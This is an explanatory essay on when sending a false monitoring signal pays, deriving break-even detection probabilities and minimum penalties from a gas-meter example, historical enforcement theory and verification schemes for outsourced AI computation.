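# When does faking a monitoring signal pay? Detection probability, penalty size and the break-even point

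## What the model describes and where it comes from

A *monitoring signal* is a reading, report or message from which one party infers what another is doing. Tax authorities rely on declared income, environmental regulators on emissions reports, and control rooms on sensor measurements. Verifying signals takes money or computing power, so recipients can rarely verify them all, and a false one has some chance of going undetected. Whether sending one benefits the sender depends on that chance and on what the sender could gain or lose.

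In this example, a factory buys natural gas through a metered pipe. The meter sends a daily reading to the supplier's controller, an old device with a slow processor, and the supplier bills the factory based on these readings. Each reading comes with an authentication tag, a short code that the meter computes from the reading and a secret key it shares with the controller. Someone who alters a reading without knowing the key can't produce the matching tag, so the controller can detect the change by recomputing the tag. But recomputing takes processor time that the controller needs for other work, so it verifies only a random share of the readings. A reading altered to show less gas use would lower the factory's bill if the controller didn't check it.

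*Integrity Assurance in Resource-Bounded Systems through Stochastic Message Authentication* (Laszka, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos, 2015) presents a scheme for devices with limited resources, such as smart cards, sensors and the control systems of power grids. Designers previously had to either verify every message or leave the device unprotected. Random verification lets them check as many messages as the hardware can handle. They can also set a separate rate for each class of message, since a false command to a car's brakes does more harm than one to its air conditioning.

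In the gas example, the factory is the *attacker*, the party that considers sending a false signal. An attacker can be an outsider or, as here, the monitored party. The supplier is the *checker*, the party that relies on the signal and can verify it at a cost. The *gain*, G, is how much more a successful forgery is worth to the attacker than honest reporting. For the factory, this is the saving on its bill. The *penalty*, F, is what the attacker loses if caught, in addition to the gain. It may include a fine, a cancelled contract and damage to its reputation. The *detection probability*, p, is the chance that the checker catches a forgery. For the factory, p equals the share of readings that the controller verifies, because recomputing the tag always exposes an altered message. Where checks can miss a forgery, p is lower than the checking rate.

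### Expected payoff

An expected payoff is an average weighted by probability: one multiplies the payoff of each possible outcome by the chance of that outcome and adds the results. Suppose that a false reading would save the factory €100, that the penalty is €400, and that the controller verifies one reading in ten. The factory then has a 90 per cent chance of gaining €100 and a 10 per cent chance of losing €400, and the expected payoff is

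0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 90 − 40 = €50.

The €50 is the average yield of a forgery over a large number of identical cases; each one leaves the factory either €100 better off or €400 worse off. Since honest reporting yields zero, faking pays. If the controller verifies three readings in ten, the expected payoff is 70 − 120, a loss of €50. If it verifies one in five, the expected gain and loss cancel. This detection probability, at which faking and honest reporting have the same expected payoff, is the *break-even probability*, p\*.

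The calculation assumes that the factory loses the €100 saving whenever the controller catches the forgery, because the supplier then bills for the true amount. This is the case of *forfeited gain*, in which p\* = G/(G+F). If the factory could keep the saving and only had to pay the €400 penalty, this would be a case of *kept gain*, with p\* = G/F, and the break-even probability would be one in four.

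### What the calculation assumes

The simplest version of the model has five assumptions, and each of them can fail in practice.

The attacker decides once whether to send a single forgery. An attacker who could forge repeatedly would collect more gains, but the risk of at least one forgery being detected would also grow. The break-even point for a single forgery would then no longer determine the attacker's best choice.

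The attacker is *risk-neutral*, meaning only the average payoff matters. An attacker who dislikes risk would stop faking at a detection probability somewhat below p\*, and one who enjoys risk would continue until the probability was somewhat above p\*.

In the model, the attacker also knows the probabilities. An attacker who misjudges them acts on the wrong estimate, so checking deters less than calculated if the attacker underestimates the chance of being caught. Laszka and colleagues deliberately assume full knowledge, following Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule of thumb in security design that defenders should assume the adversary knows how the defence works. Their attacker can therefore work out the checking rates.

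The checking rate is fixed, and the checker has *commitment*, meaning it can announce a rate and be believed to keep to it. If the checker could revise the rate after guessing what the attacker will do, the calculation would become a game, in which each side's best choice depends on the other's.

Finally, the model assumes that honest reporting has a payoff of zero. If the checker sometimes judges an honest signal fake and penalises it, honest reporting has an expected loss. The higher the chance of this happening, called the *false alarm rate*, a, the higher the detection probability must be to make faking the worse option.

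Economists who study law enforcement have already dealt with most of these failures. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) sets out a core theory and then extends it to complications such as errors, repeat offenders, self-reporting and imperfect knowledge of the probability and size of sanctions. The simple threshold is still useful as a definite baseline for each correction.

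### From smuggling to sensors

An algebraic form of the calculation dates from 1764. The Milanese jurist Cesare Beccaria, in *Tentativa analítica sobre o contrabando* (a Portuguese translation of a short essay of that year), considered merchants who try to slip goods past customs, where the usual punishment is loss of the goods. He wanted to know how much of a consignment a merchant must get through in order to finish with the same capital as before, given that the treasury seizes the rest. Let the goods be worth u, the duty on them t, and the portion that gets through x. The merchant breaks even when

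x + tx/u = u,

that is, when the goods that pass, together with the duty saved on them, are worth as much as the whole consignment. Hence x = u²/(u+t). The share seized at that point is t/(u+t), which is the formula for forfeited gain with the unpaid duty as G and the goods as F. A consignment worth 400 with a duty of 100 breaks even when customs officers seize a fifth of it, the same one in five as for the gas meter. When the duty equals the value of the goods, the merchant can afford to lose half.

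Beccaria meant the result for people who set tariffs. They could use it to judge how much smuggling to expect from merchants even after some seizures. It also showed that raising a duty without increasing vigilance makes smuggling easier to sustain. A note to the translation adds that states with high duties came to impose heavy penalties on top of confiscation, which here means raising F. But Beccaria did not claim much precision for the method. Maifreda (2018), in *Reading Il Caffè*, a study of the journal that printed the essay, points out how cautiously the essay opens. Beccaria held that algebra could serve the political sciences only up to a point, because their subject depends on many separate decisions and on passions that nobody can measure exactly.

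Beccaria stated the principle in words in his better-known book of the same year, *Essay on Crimes and Punishments*. He argued that a punishment has its effect if the harm it does the offender exceeds the good expected from the crime, counting both the certainty of the punishment and the loss of the expected advantage. The loss of the expected advantage is an early statement of forfeited gain. He also drew an upper limit from this comparison, calling any greater severity superfluous and tyrannical.

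Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) turned the principle into numbered rules. Under the first, the value of the punishment must outweigh the profit of the offence. Bentham chose the word "value" over "quantity" because an uncertain or distant punishment influences the offender less than its size suggests, while the profit is usually more certain and comes sooner. Under his seventh rule, the magnitude of a punishment must therefore rise in proportion as its certainty falls. The eighth makes the same adjustment for delay.

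Where an offence was committed for money, was very unlikely to be detected and suggested a habit, Bentham wanted the punishment to reflect the undetected offences that the offender had probably committed as well as the one that came to light. One of his examples was fraud against the coinage, which is similar to faking a monitoring signal because people rely on a coin as evidence of its metal much as they rely on a reading as evidence of a gas flow. A counterfeiter penalised for only one coin in a thousand would still profit.

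Bentham also answered the objection that offenders do not reason this way. He replied that everyone calculates, some less exactly than others, and that the desire for money is the passion most given to calculation. This empirical claim is bolder than Beccaria's position, and Bentham offered no measurements to support it, though it is more plausible for a firm considering a false report than for a man in a rage.

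According to Polinsky and Shavell, the subject then lay almost dormant in economics until the late 1960s. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, the reprint of an article that first appeared in 1968, revived it by applying the economist's ordinary analysis of choice. A person commits an offence, in this account, if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield in other activities. (Utility is a measure of how much an outcome is worth to the person, which need not rise in step with money.) Offenders therefore need no special motivation; their benefits and costs differ from those of other people. Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as

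p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where Y is the income from the offence, including any psychological reward, f is the money equivalent of the punishment, p is the probability of conviction and U is the utility function. Y appears in both terms, so Becker's offender keeps the proceeds even after conviction. For a risk-neutral person the expression shrinks to Y − pf, the kept-gain version of the gas meter sum.

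The utility function matters when offenders differ in their attitudes to risk. Raising the probability of conviction by some percentage and lowering the punishment by the same percentage leaves the average loss unchanged but alters the spread of outcomes. Becker showed that a risk-neutral offender responds equally to the same percentage increase in probability or punishment, a risk-averse one responds more to punishment, and a risk-seeking one responds more to probability. He denied that this requires offenders to have perfect knowledge or to calculate at lightning speed.

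Polinsky and Shavell credit Becker with the first formal economic statement of the enforcement problem and with adding the choice of detection probability to Bentham's analysis. The first credit seems slightly generous given Beccaria's equation, although Beccaria treated only one offence and took the vigilance of customs officers as given. Becker treated vigilance as something a government buys, so he could ask how much of it to buy and how far heavier penalties could replace it.

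Economists soon applied the approach to offences that consist of a false report. *The theory of tax evasion* (2004), a retrospective survey, starts from a 1972 model by Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo. In that model, evading tax resembles choosing an investment portfolio, where undeclared income is a risky asset with a good return if there is no audit and a bad one if there is. In the standard model of environmental enforcement, a firm complies when compliance costs it no more than the expected penalty. The approach reached computer security later. The attacker in Laszka and colleagues' model weighs the damage that forged messages can do against a punishment F for getting caught. This attacker is clearly derived from Becker's offender, although Laszka and colleagues place their model within game theory.

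### How a false signal differs from an ordinary offence

A burglary leaves traces that the burglar does not control, so the householder knows that something was stolen but may not know who took it. Polinsky and Shavell explain much of the division between private lawsuits and public policing by whether victims know who injured them. Those who know can sue, and where victims cannot easily find out, the state has more reason to investigate. A successful forger leaves the checker knowing less than either kind of victim, because the forger has falsified the signal that would have revealed the wrong, so a supplier who receives a plausible reading does not know that there is anything to report.

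This changes what p means. Becker defined the probability of conviction as the ratio of offences cleared by conviction to all offences, and for burglary one can at least try to count them. Successful forgeries go uncounted, so a checker who has caught few may be facing honest senders or skilled forgers. The attacker can also influence p by making a better forgery or learning which signals the checker tends to verify. Laszka and colleagues have the receiver decide on each message independently because any pattern over time could give the attacker an edge.

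The difficulty is greatest where the monitored party produces the evidence. Shimshack and Ward (2002) observe that enforcement of American standards for conventional water pollutants rests largely on self-reported data. Under such a system, a firm decides separately how much to discharge and how much to admit. A firm that admits a violation is almost certain to be penalized, so much of the gain from a false report comes from avoiding that penalty. The firm faces a further penalty for concealment only if the regulator discovers it. Authentication tags would not help much here. A valid tag shows that a message came unaltered from a device that holds the key, but a firm that controls the device can make it send a false figure with a valid tag. The regulator needs some evidence that the firm does not supply, such as an inspection or a separate measurement.

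A forger also loses more from detection than many other offenders do. Becker's offender keeps the income from the offence even when caught, like a thief who has already spent the money. But a false signal has value only while the checker believes it, and in Laszka and colleagues' payoffs, a detected attacker gains nothing from the attack and also loses F. Whether this fits a particular case depends largely on when the forgery is detected. If the gas supplier catches the false reading before sending the bill, the factory never receives its €100. If an auditor finds it a year later and the supplier cannot recover the money, the factory keeps the €100. With a penalty of €400 and a detection probability of 22 per cent, the factory would lose €10 on average in the first case and make €12 in the second.

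## Writing the payoff and finding the break-even point

The forfeited-gain and kept-gain versions differ only in whether a caught attacker keeps the gain. The example from here on is the gas meter again, with G = 10 and F = 40 in tens of euros.

### The two formulas

With a forfeited gain, the attacker gets G with probability 1 − p. With probability p, the attacker gets nothing from the forgery and pays F. The expected payoff is therefore

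(1 − p)G − pF.

Multiplying out the first term gives G − pG − pF, and collecting the terms in p gives

G − p(G + F).

Faking breaks even when this equals zero, which means p(G + F) = G. Dividing both sides by G + F gives

p\* = G/(G + F).

In the example, the threshold is 10/50, or 0.2. Only the ratio of penalty to gain matters, because dividing the top and bottom of the formula by G gives 1/(1 + F/G). A penalty of four times the gain puts the threshold at 0.2, whether the sums are €100 and €400 or €10 million and €40 million. Laszka and colleagues prove the same threshold for their message authentication scheme.

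With a kept gain, the attacker has G in both outcomes and pays F in one of them:

(1 − p)G + p(G − F) = G − pF.

This equals zero when

p\* = G/F,

which is 10/40, or 0.25. Here the checker may have no solution at all. A probability cannot exceed 1, so if F is smaller than G, no amount of checking deters. An attacker who gains 10 and risks a penalty of 8 finishes 2 ahead even if the checker catches every forgery. With a forfeited gain, the same penalty of 8 would deter at any detection probability above 10/18, or about 0.56.

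Between the two lies the case in which the attacker loses part of the gain. Klick and Mungan (2014), in *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts and Implied Risk Preferences*, cover all of these cases with one expression. If r is the share of the gain that a caught attacker loses, the payoff is

G − prG − pF,

and it follows that p\* = G/(rG + F). Setting r to 0 gives the kept-gain formula and setting it to 1 gives the forfeited-gain formula. If the gas supplier can recover half of the factory's saving, the threshold is 10/45, or about 0.22. Even without any confiscation r may be above zero. Klick and Mungan point out that an offender in prison has to wait to enjoy the proceeds, which makes them worth less.

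They also separate two similar ways of losing the gain. An authority can confiscate the proceeds of a completed offence, or it can catch the offender before there are any proceeds. If the authority always confiscates, more detection automatically means more lost gains, but it does not necessarily mean that more offenders are caught before completion. Suppose that the gas supplier's controller catches 10 per cent of forgeries before billing, and that an auditor catches another 10 per cent when the money is beyond recovery. The total detection probability is 0.2, the break-even point for a forfeited gain. Yet faking still pays, with an expected payoff of 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 − 0.1 × 30 = 1, because the factory keeps its gain of 10 when the auditor catches it and so loses only 30.

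### Which formula applies

As with the gas bill, the choice depends on whether the benefit reaches the attacker before the check and, if it does, whether anyone can take it back. Avoided spending is harder to reverse than an incorrect bill. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a firm that saves money by not installing pollution control equipment. If the firm falsely reports that the equipment is running and an inspector finds out a year later, the firm has already saved a year's costs. The regulator can still charge the firm an equal sum, but should then count that sum only once, either as a recovered gain or as part of F.

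Recent proposals for checking outsourced AI work show how much the timing of payment matters. In these schemes, a provider runs a model for a customer and puts down a deposit. Other parties repeat a random sample of the work, and the provider loses some or all of the deposit if the results reveal cheating.

Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, consider providers that answer queries with a large language model and could secretly substitute a cheaper one. The provider receives its fee on delivery, because waiting for a possible re-run would bring back the delay the design is meant to avoid. A provider caught cheating therefore keeps both the fee and the saving on computation, and loses only part of its deposit. For a single query, honesty pays at least as well as cheating if the chance of a re-run (p) times the amount confiscated (F)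 is at least as large as the saving (G), which is the kept-gain condition, pF ≥ G. With the paper's illustrative values, a re-run rate of 1 per cent and confiscation of 20 per cent of the deposit, the deposit must be at least 500 times the saving on one query.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order of payment. The provider trains a model for its owner and commits to a record of the training before anyone draws the sample for checking. A committee then replays the sampled parts, and the provider receives its fee only if all of them pass. A provider that skipped some of the computation keeps that saving even if it loses the fee, so *OVIG* requires the deposit to cover the avoided training cost, the committee's pay and any private benefit from the deviation. Withholding the fee adds a further loss.

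That further loss can be large. Suppose a job pays 100, honest work costs the provider 70, a shortcut costs 60, and the provider has a deposit of 40 at risk. The gain from cheating is 10. If the customer pays on delivery, the break-even probability is 10/40, or 0.25. If the customer pays only after the check, a caught provider loses the 100 in fees as well as the deposit, and the break-even probability falls to 10/140, or about 0.07. The checker could then deter the shortcut with less than a third of the checking and the same deposit.

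In mixed cases like this one, it is safer to write down the attacker's payoff in all three situations than to choose a label. The break-even probability is always

p\* = (undetected − honest) / (undetected − caught).

The provider that waits for its fee gets 40 if it fakes undetected, 30 if it reports honestly and −100 if it is caught faking, so the break-even detection probability is again 10/140. If the payoff from honest reporting is set to zero, the formula's denominator is G + F when a provider caught faking loses the gain, and F when it keeps the gain.

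The two denominators are easy to confuse. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which operators run language models and anyone can dispute a published result. The paper writes the expected payoff from cheating in the forfeited-gain form, which implies a threshold of G/(G + F), but the caption of its payoff diagram gives the threshold as G/F. For a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40, the formula gives 0.2 and the caption gives 0.25. A checker who followed the caption would only check more than necessary. The opposite mistake is worse, because if the attacker keeps the gain even when caught, a detection probability of 0.2 leaves an expected profit of 2 from faking.

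The correct threshold for EigenAI depends on the operator's motive. Results remain provisional during a dispute period, and a successful dispute replaces the false output. An operator who falsified the ruling on a bet to win it would lose the winnings if the correction came before the payout, but one who ran a cheaper model to save money would keep the saving. Shang and colleagues, who include EigenAI among the systems their model represents, have the second kind of operator in mind, and G/F is the correct threshold for that operator.

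### From profit to loss

The table gives the expected payoff from a single forgery in the running example.

| Detection probability p | Forfeited gain: 10 − 50p | Kept gain: 10 − 40p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.25 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −15 | −10 |
| 0.9 | −35 | −26 |
| 1 | −40 | −30 |

The forfeited-gain payoff, plotted against p, is a straight line that falls from +G, where the checker never catches a forgery, to −F, where it always does. Its slope is −(G + F), so each extra percentage point of detection lowers the payoff by half a unit in the example. The line crosses zero at p\*. The kept-gain line also starts at +G but has a shallower slope of −F, so it ends at G − F.

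Even when detection is almost certain, the expected payoff from faking is negative only if the attacker has something to lose besides the gain. Suppose that the penalty F is zero and the forgery costs nothing to make. If a detected attacker forfeits the gain, the expected payoff is (1 − p)G. With G = 10, the attacker still expects 0.1 from each forgery at a detection probability of 0.99, and at 1 the payoff is zero, which leaves the attacker no worse off than an honest sender. If the attacker keeps the gain even when detected, the expected payoff is 10 at every detection probability.

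If a supplier only corrects false readings, its checks reduce the factory's expected profit from faking but never turn it into a loss. Even a small penalty makes faking a loss on average when detection is nearly certain. If F is 1 and the factory forfeits its gain when caught, the break-even probability is 10/11, or about 0.91. If F is 0.1, it is about 0.99.

### When forging costs something

Making a false signal may take equipment, staff time or the help of an insider. Let c be the extra cost of forging compared with honest reporting, and assume that the attacker pays it whether or not the checker catches the forgery. With a forfeited gain, the payoff becomes

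(1 − p)G − pF − c,

and the break-even probability becomes

p\* = (G − c)/(G + F).

If the attacker keeps the gain when caught, the break-even probability is (G − c)/F. In the running example, a forging cost of 2 lowers the threshold from 0.2 to 0.16 if the gain is forfeited and from 0.25 to 0.2 if it is kept. If c is at least as large as G, forging does not pay even without any checks. A forging cost can also make the payoff change sign without a penalty. If F is zero, the forfeited gain is 10 and the forging cost is 1, the attacker breaks even at a detection probability of 0.9 and loses money above it.

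If the attacker forfeits the gain when caught, subtracting the cost from the gain at the start and using the result as G gives a slightly wrong threshold, because it treats the forging cost as refunded on detection. For example, a net gain of 8 and a penalty of 40 would give a threshold of 8/48, or about 0.17, instead of the correct 0.16.

Raising the cost of forging can be more effective than raising the penalty by the same amount, because the attacker pays the cost every time and the penalty only when caught. In the example, one extra unit of forging cost lowers the break-even probability from 0.2 to 0.18, while one extra unit of penalty lowers it by only about 0.004. At a probability of 0.2, the attacker expects to pay the penalty once in five forgeries, so it takes about five units of penalty to match one unit of cost. This favours tamper-resistant meters if they don't cost the checker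 too much.

### The smallest sufficient penalty

Often the checking rate is fixed by a budget and the checker wants to know what penalty would be enough. Setting the forfeited-gain payoff to zero and solving for F gives

F = G(1 − p)/p.

The fraction (1 − p)/p is the odds that a forgery escapes detection. At a detection probability of 0.2, four forgeries pass for each one the checker catches, so the penalty must be four times the gain. If the forger keeps the gain even when caught, the smallest sufficient penalty is G/p, which is larger by G. A forging cost of c lowers either penalty by c/p, to a minimum of zero.

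| Detection probability p | Penalty as a multiple of G, forfeited gain | Penalty for G = 10, forfeited gain | Penalty for G = 10, kept gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 990 | 1,000 |
| 0.02 | 49 | 490 | 500 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 190 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 90 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 40 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 3.33 | 13.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 11.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 10.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10.10 |

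Recovering the gain cuts the necessary penalty by nine-tenths when the detection probability is 0.9, but by only a hundredth when it is 0.01. This seems at odds with *Forfeiture of Illegal Gain*, an economic review of confiscation laws, which finds confiscation a useful complement to fines for offences with a very low probability of detection. Those offences, however, come in series of small units that the victims do not notice. Confiscation could make a real difference if the court also took the gains from the earlier, undetected offences, but taking only the gain from the detected one would add little to the fine.

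The kept-gain penalty resembles a formula from the economics of law enforcement, in which the best fine is the harm from an offence divided by the probability of punishment. *Deterrence and Damages*, an article about this rule and its alternatives, calls it the "multiplier principle". A fine based on harm leaves people free to commit an offence that is worth more to them than the harm it does. But the penalty in the table is meant only to make a particular forgery unprofitable, so the checker needs to know the attacker's gain.

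In *Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) give an example in which the two figures differ. A precaution costing $700 would prevent harm of $1,000, and the authority detects a quarter of those who neglect it. Harm divided by probability gives a fine of $4,000. But a fine just over $2,800 would be enough to persuade people to take the precaution, because its expected value would exceed $700. The $2,800 threshold is G/p, where G is the $700 that the offender saves and keeps even if caught.

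The forfeited-gain formula resembles one for punitive damages. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue that courts should ordinarily award damages beyond the harm done only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. If the total payment should be the harm divided by p, and ordinary damages already cover the harm, the extra is the harm times (1 − p)/p. Like the penalty for a forfeited gain, it falls to zero when detection is certain.

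Polinsky and Shavell also use the multiplier to show how a heavier fine can replace some detection. In *Public Enforcement of Law* they raise the fine from $4,000 to $10,000 and lower the probability from 25 to 10 per cent. The expected fine stays at $1,000, so deterrence is unchanged and the authority spends less on enforcement. This substitution is exact only when offenders keep their gains. If detection also forfeits the gain, lowering p means the attacker loses the gain less often, and the fine has to make up for that too. In the running example, a penalty of 40 at a detection probability of 0.2 brings the attacker to break-even. Doubling the penalty to 80 and halving the probability to 0.1 leaves the expected penalty at 8, but the attacker now expects 0.9 × 10 − 8 = 1. The penalty would have to be 90 to restore break-even.

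Klick and Mungan show that when an offender loses at least part of the gain on being caught, a given percentage increase in the detection probability deters a risk-neutral offender more than the same percentage increase in the penalty. Becker's finding that the two deter a risk-neutral offender equally depends on his assumption that the offender keeps the gain even when caught. A checker who can stop or recover the gain therefore has somewhat more reason to invest in detection than a model where the offender keeps it would suggest.

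### Errors in the detection probability

The required penalty rises steeply as p approaches zero. It increases by 500 when p falls from 0.02 to 0.01, but by only about 0.4 when p falls from 0.51 to 0.50. When detection is rare, slightly overestimating p can therefore leave the penalty far too low.

The effect on the attacker's payoff has a simple form. Suppose that the checker believes the detection probability to be q and sets the smallest penalty that would suffice at q, when the true probability is p. Substituting that penalty into the payoff gives

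G(1 − p/q),

for a forfeited and a kept gain alike. If the checker believes that it catches 2 per cent of forgeries and really catches 1 per cent, the attacker expects 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5, half of the full gain. If it believes 51 per cent and really catches 50, the attacker expects only about 0.2. Both estimates are wrong by one percentage point, but the first is wrong by a factor of two.

In the formula, a proportional error also does equal damage at any detection rate. A checker who thinks it catches 80 per cent of forgeries but catches 40 loses half of the gain too. Such an error is hard to make when detection is common, because the checker would have to overlook a very large number of forgeries, but a few missed forgeries in a hundred can be enough when detection is rare.

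If the checker instead underestimates p, the penalty will be higher than necessary. A checker who believes that p is 0.01 when it is 0.02 sets the penalty at 990 instead of 490. Faking then has an expected loss of 10, so the penalty still deters it, but the higher penalty does more harm if the checker sometimes applies it to honest senders.

### Exactly at break-even

At p\*, a risk-neutral attacker is indifferent between faking and honest reporting, so the model can't predict the choice without an extra assumption. Polinsky and Shavell assume for simplicity that an indifferent person does not commit the offence. Laszka and colleagues also resolve ties in the defender's favour, and explain that the rule has a negligible effect in practice. The rule avoids cases in which no best strategy exists. If an indifferent attacker chose to forge, the checker would want the lowest probability above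 0.2, but there isn't one, because 0.21 would deter, and so would 0.201 and 0.2001.

Su and colleagues set a stricter condition, requiring a dishonest provider to have a lower expected payoff than an honest one. This is the better standard for setting a real checking rate, because G, F and p are all estimates. At a detection probability of 0.2 and a penalty of 40, an attacker who gains 10 breaks even, but one who gains 11 expects a profit of 0.8.

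The same equation, solved for the gain, shows how much room a policy leaves. With a forfeited gain, a checking rate and penalty deter any forgery worth less than

G = pF/(1 − p).

Raising the penalty from 40 to 50 at a detection probability of 0.2 increases this limit from 10 to 12.5. Raising the detection probability to 0.25 and leaving the penalty at 40 increases it to about 13.3. With either change, the attacker with a gain of 11 has an expected loss.

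## Estimating the gain and choosing the penalty

Before using the break-even formulas, a checker needs values for G and F. The loss the checker fears may be very different from what the attacker would gain, and the penalty in a contract may be more than the attacker could pay.

### What belongs in the gain

The gain is the attacker's private benefit compared with honest reporting. Polinsky and Shavell distinguish it from the harm to others. In their example, a firm can either discharge a pollutant or pay to take it to a disposal site. The firm's gain from discharging is the transport cost it saves, however much damage the pollutant does. A penalty based on the harm can therefore be higher than necessary, as in their example of the $700 precaution.

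A penalty based on the damage can also be too low. Suppose transport costs 10, the damage is 4, and the regulator detects one false report in five. A regulator who used the damage as G would set a penalty of 4 / 0.2 = 20. The firm, which keeps its saving even when caught, would expect a profit of 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6 from a report that hides the discharge.

When a forgery only moves money from one party to another, the forger's gain equals the victim's loss. The supplier loses every euro missing from the factory's gas bill. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) notes that currency is worth as much to a criminal as to society, but goods that have no market price independent of who owns them are worth less to the criminal. The victim's loss is therefore a sensible upper limit on G for thefts of money or goods.

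Equating the gain with the damage is also a reasonable worst case when the checker does not know what the attacker wants, or when the attacker wants the damage itself. A saboteur who sends a false command to a car's brakes neither saves nor collects money, so the damage may be the only available measure of the gain. Laszka and colleagues model their attacker this way. But the assumption is unsafe when the gain is an avoided cost, which can exceed the harm, as in the pollution example. The worst case is then the full cost of compliance.

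Attackers also differ in how much they stand to gain. A checker that knows only the range should set G to the highest gain it wants to deter. G measures only the strength of the temptation, so the checker does not have to decide whether the gain has any value to society. Economists disagree about that. Becker subtracts offenders' gains from the harm they do, while Stigler doubts that society places any positive value on what someone gains from a murder or an arson.

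For a firm that reports its own violations, G includes the fine it would pay for admitting one. If that fine is the only part of G, raising it from 10 to 30 triples the gain from concealment. Suppose a firm caught concealing a violation must pay the fine for the violation as well as F. At a detection probability of 0.2, F must then rise from 40 to 120 to keep the firm at break-even. Raising the fine for violations without raising the penalty for false reports therefore makes lying more attractive.

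### What belongs in the penalty

F should include everything the attacker would lose in addition to the gain: fines the authority can collect, deposits it can confiscate, customers who leave, and exclusion from future business. Some losses are not monetary. Becker converts a prison term into money by adding the prisoner's lost earnings, discounted to the present, to the value the prisoner places on lost freedom and consumption. The same prison term therefore costs more to someone who could earn more outside.

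Exclusion from a market can be valued in the same way. Suppose a provider earns a profit of 5 a year from a customer who would exclude it for four years after a forgery. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the lost profit is worth about 16 today. If the provider could earn 3 a year elsewhere, it would lose only 2 a year, or about 6 in today's terms. The loss would be smaller still if the provider could return under another name.

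An announced penalty must also be reduced to the amount the checker can expect to collect. For a deposit, as in Shang and colleagues' scheme, that is only the part confiscated for a single offence. If an authority collects a fine of 40 from only half of the forgers it catches, F averages 20, and the break-even probability when caught forgers forfeit their gain rises from 0.2 to 0.33.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, object that writers on accident law treat injurers who disappear and injurers who cannot pay as the same problem. The distinction matters here because disappearing lowers the detection probability p, while being unable to pay lowers the penalty F. More investigators may find a forger who has disappeared, but they can't collect a penalty of 40 from a forger who has only 15.

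### Large penalties with rare checks

For a given G, a checker can reach break-even with many combinations of p and F. Becker argued that a severe but unlikely punishment deters risk-neutral offenders as well as a mild but likely one, and costs less because it needs fewer police and courts. On these assumptions, the loss to society is smallest when the probability is close to zero and the punishment is very large.

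Polinsky and Shavell prove that the best fine is an offender's entire wealth. If the fine were lower, the authority could raise it and cut its spending on detection so that the expected fine stayed the same. The same people would offend, but the authority would spend less, so the lower fine could not have been the best one. Polinsky and Shavell treat a fine as a transfer that costs society nothing. They would use fines up to the offender's wealth before adding a prison term, because prison needs guards and buildings.

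The gas supplier's saving is easy to calculate. With G = 10 and a forfeited gain, the factory breaks even in each row of the table.

| Penalty F | Detection probability | Checks per 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.2 | 200 |
| 90 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 190 | 0.05 | 50 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 9,990 | 0.001 | 1 |

Most of the saving comes from the first increases in the penalty. Raising it from 40 to 190 saves the supplier 150 checks, but raising it from 990 to 9,990 saves only nine, while adding 9,000 to what the factory would owe. Becker's argument therefore supports a fairly large penalty much better than an enormous one.

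Becker thought the saving explained some actual policy. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, English-speaking countries tended to punish convicted criminals severely but catch few of them. He suggested that governments come under steady pressure to choose this combination because more police and judges visibly cost money, while harsher punishment with fewer convictions has no obvious cost.

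*Employee Crime, Monitoring, and the Efficiency Wage Hypothesis*, by Dickens, Katz and colleagues, finds overwhelming evidence that firms spend a great deal on detecting misconduct and do not impose extremely large penalties. *Are Efficiency Wages Efficient?*, by Dickens, Katz and Lang, considers workers who post a bond, a sum they lose if the employer catches them cheating. Monitoring costs money and asking for a larger bond costs nothing, so firms should instead demand huge bonds and spend nothing on monitoring. The most plausible reasons firms don't do this, according to *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, by Summers, Dickens and colleagues, are legal restrictions on penalty clauses in contracts and the damage that harsh punishment does to morale.

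Neither reason appears in the break-even formula, which assumes that the checker can choose F freely and that p does not depend on F. Most of the serious objections to Becker's argument challenge one of these assumptions.

### Attackers who cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies people who may cause more harm than they can pay for. A person is "judgment proof" if a court cannot collect the full amount it awards against them. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because they cannot lose the other $70,000.

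Suppose the supplier can collect only 15 from the factory. The break-even probability rises from 0.2 to 10/25, or 0.4, if the factory forfeits its gain when caught, and from 0.25 to 10/15, or about 0.67, if it keeps the gain. The damage is far greater if the supplier has followed Becker's advice, set a penalty of 990 and cut its checks to one reading in a hundred. The factory's expected payoff from faking is then 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 15 = 9.75, almost the whole gain of 10.

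A deposit solves this problem if it is large enough, because the checker holds the money before the attacker sends anything. The closest arrangement economists have analysed in detail is a rule that only people with a certain amount of assets may take part in an activity. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such a rule keeps out those with the least to lose, who would also take the least care. But it also excludes some poorer people whose participation would bring more benefit than harm. In his earlier article, Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars in losses but has expected losses of only about $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would shut out firms willing to pay the $100,000.

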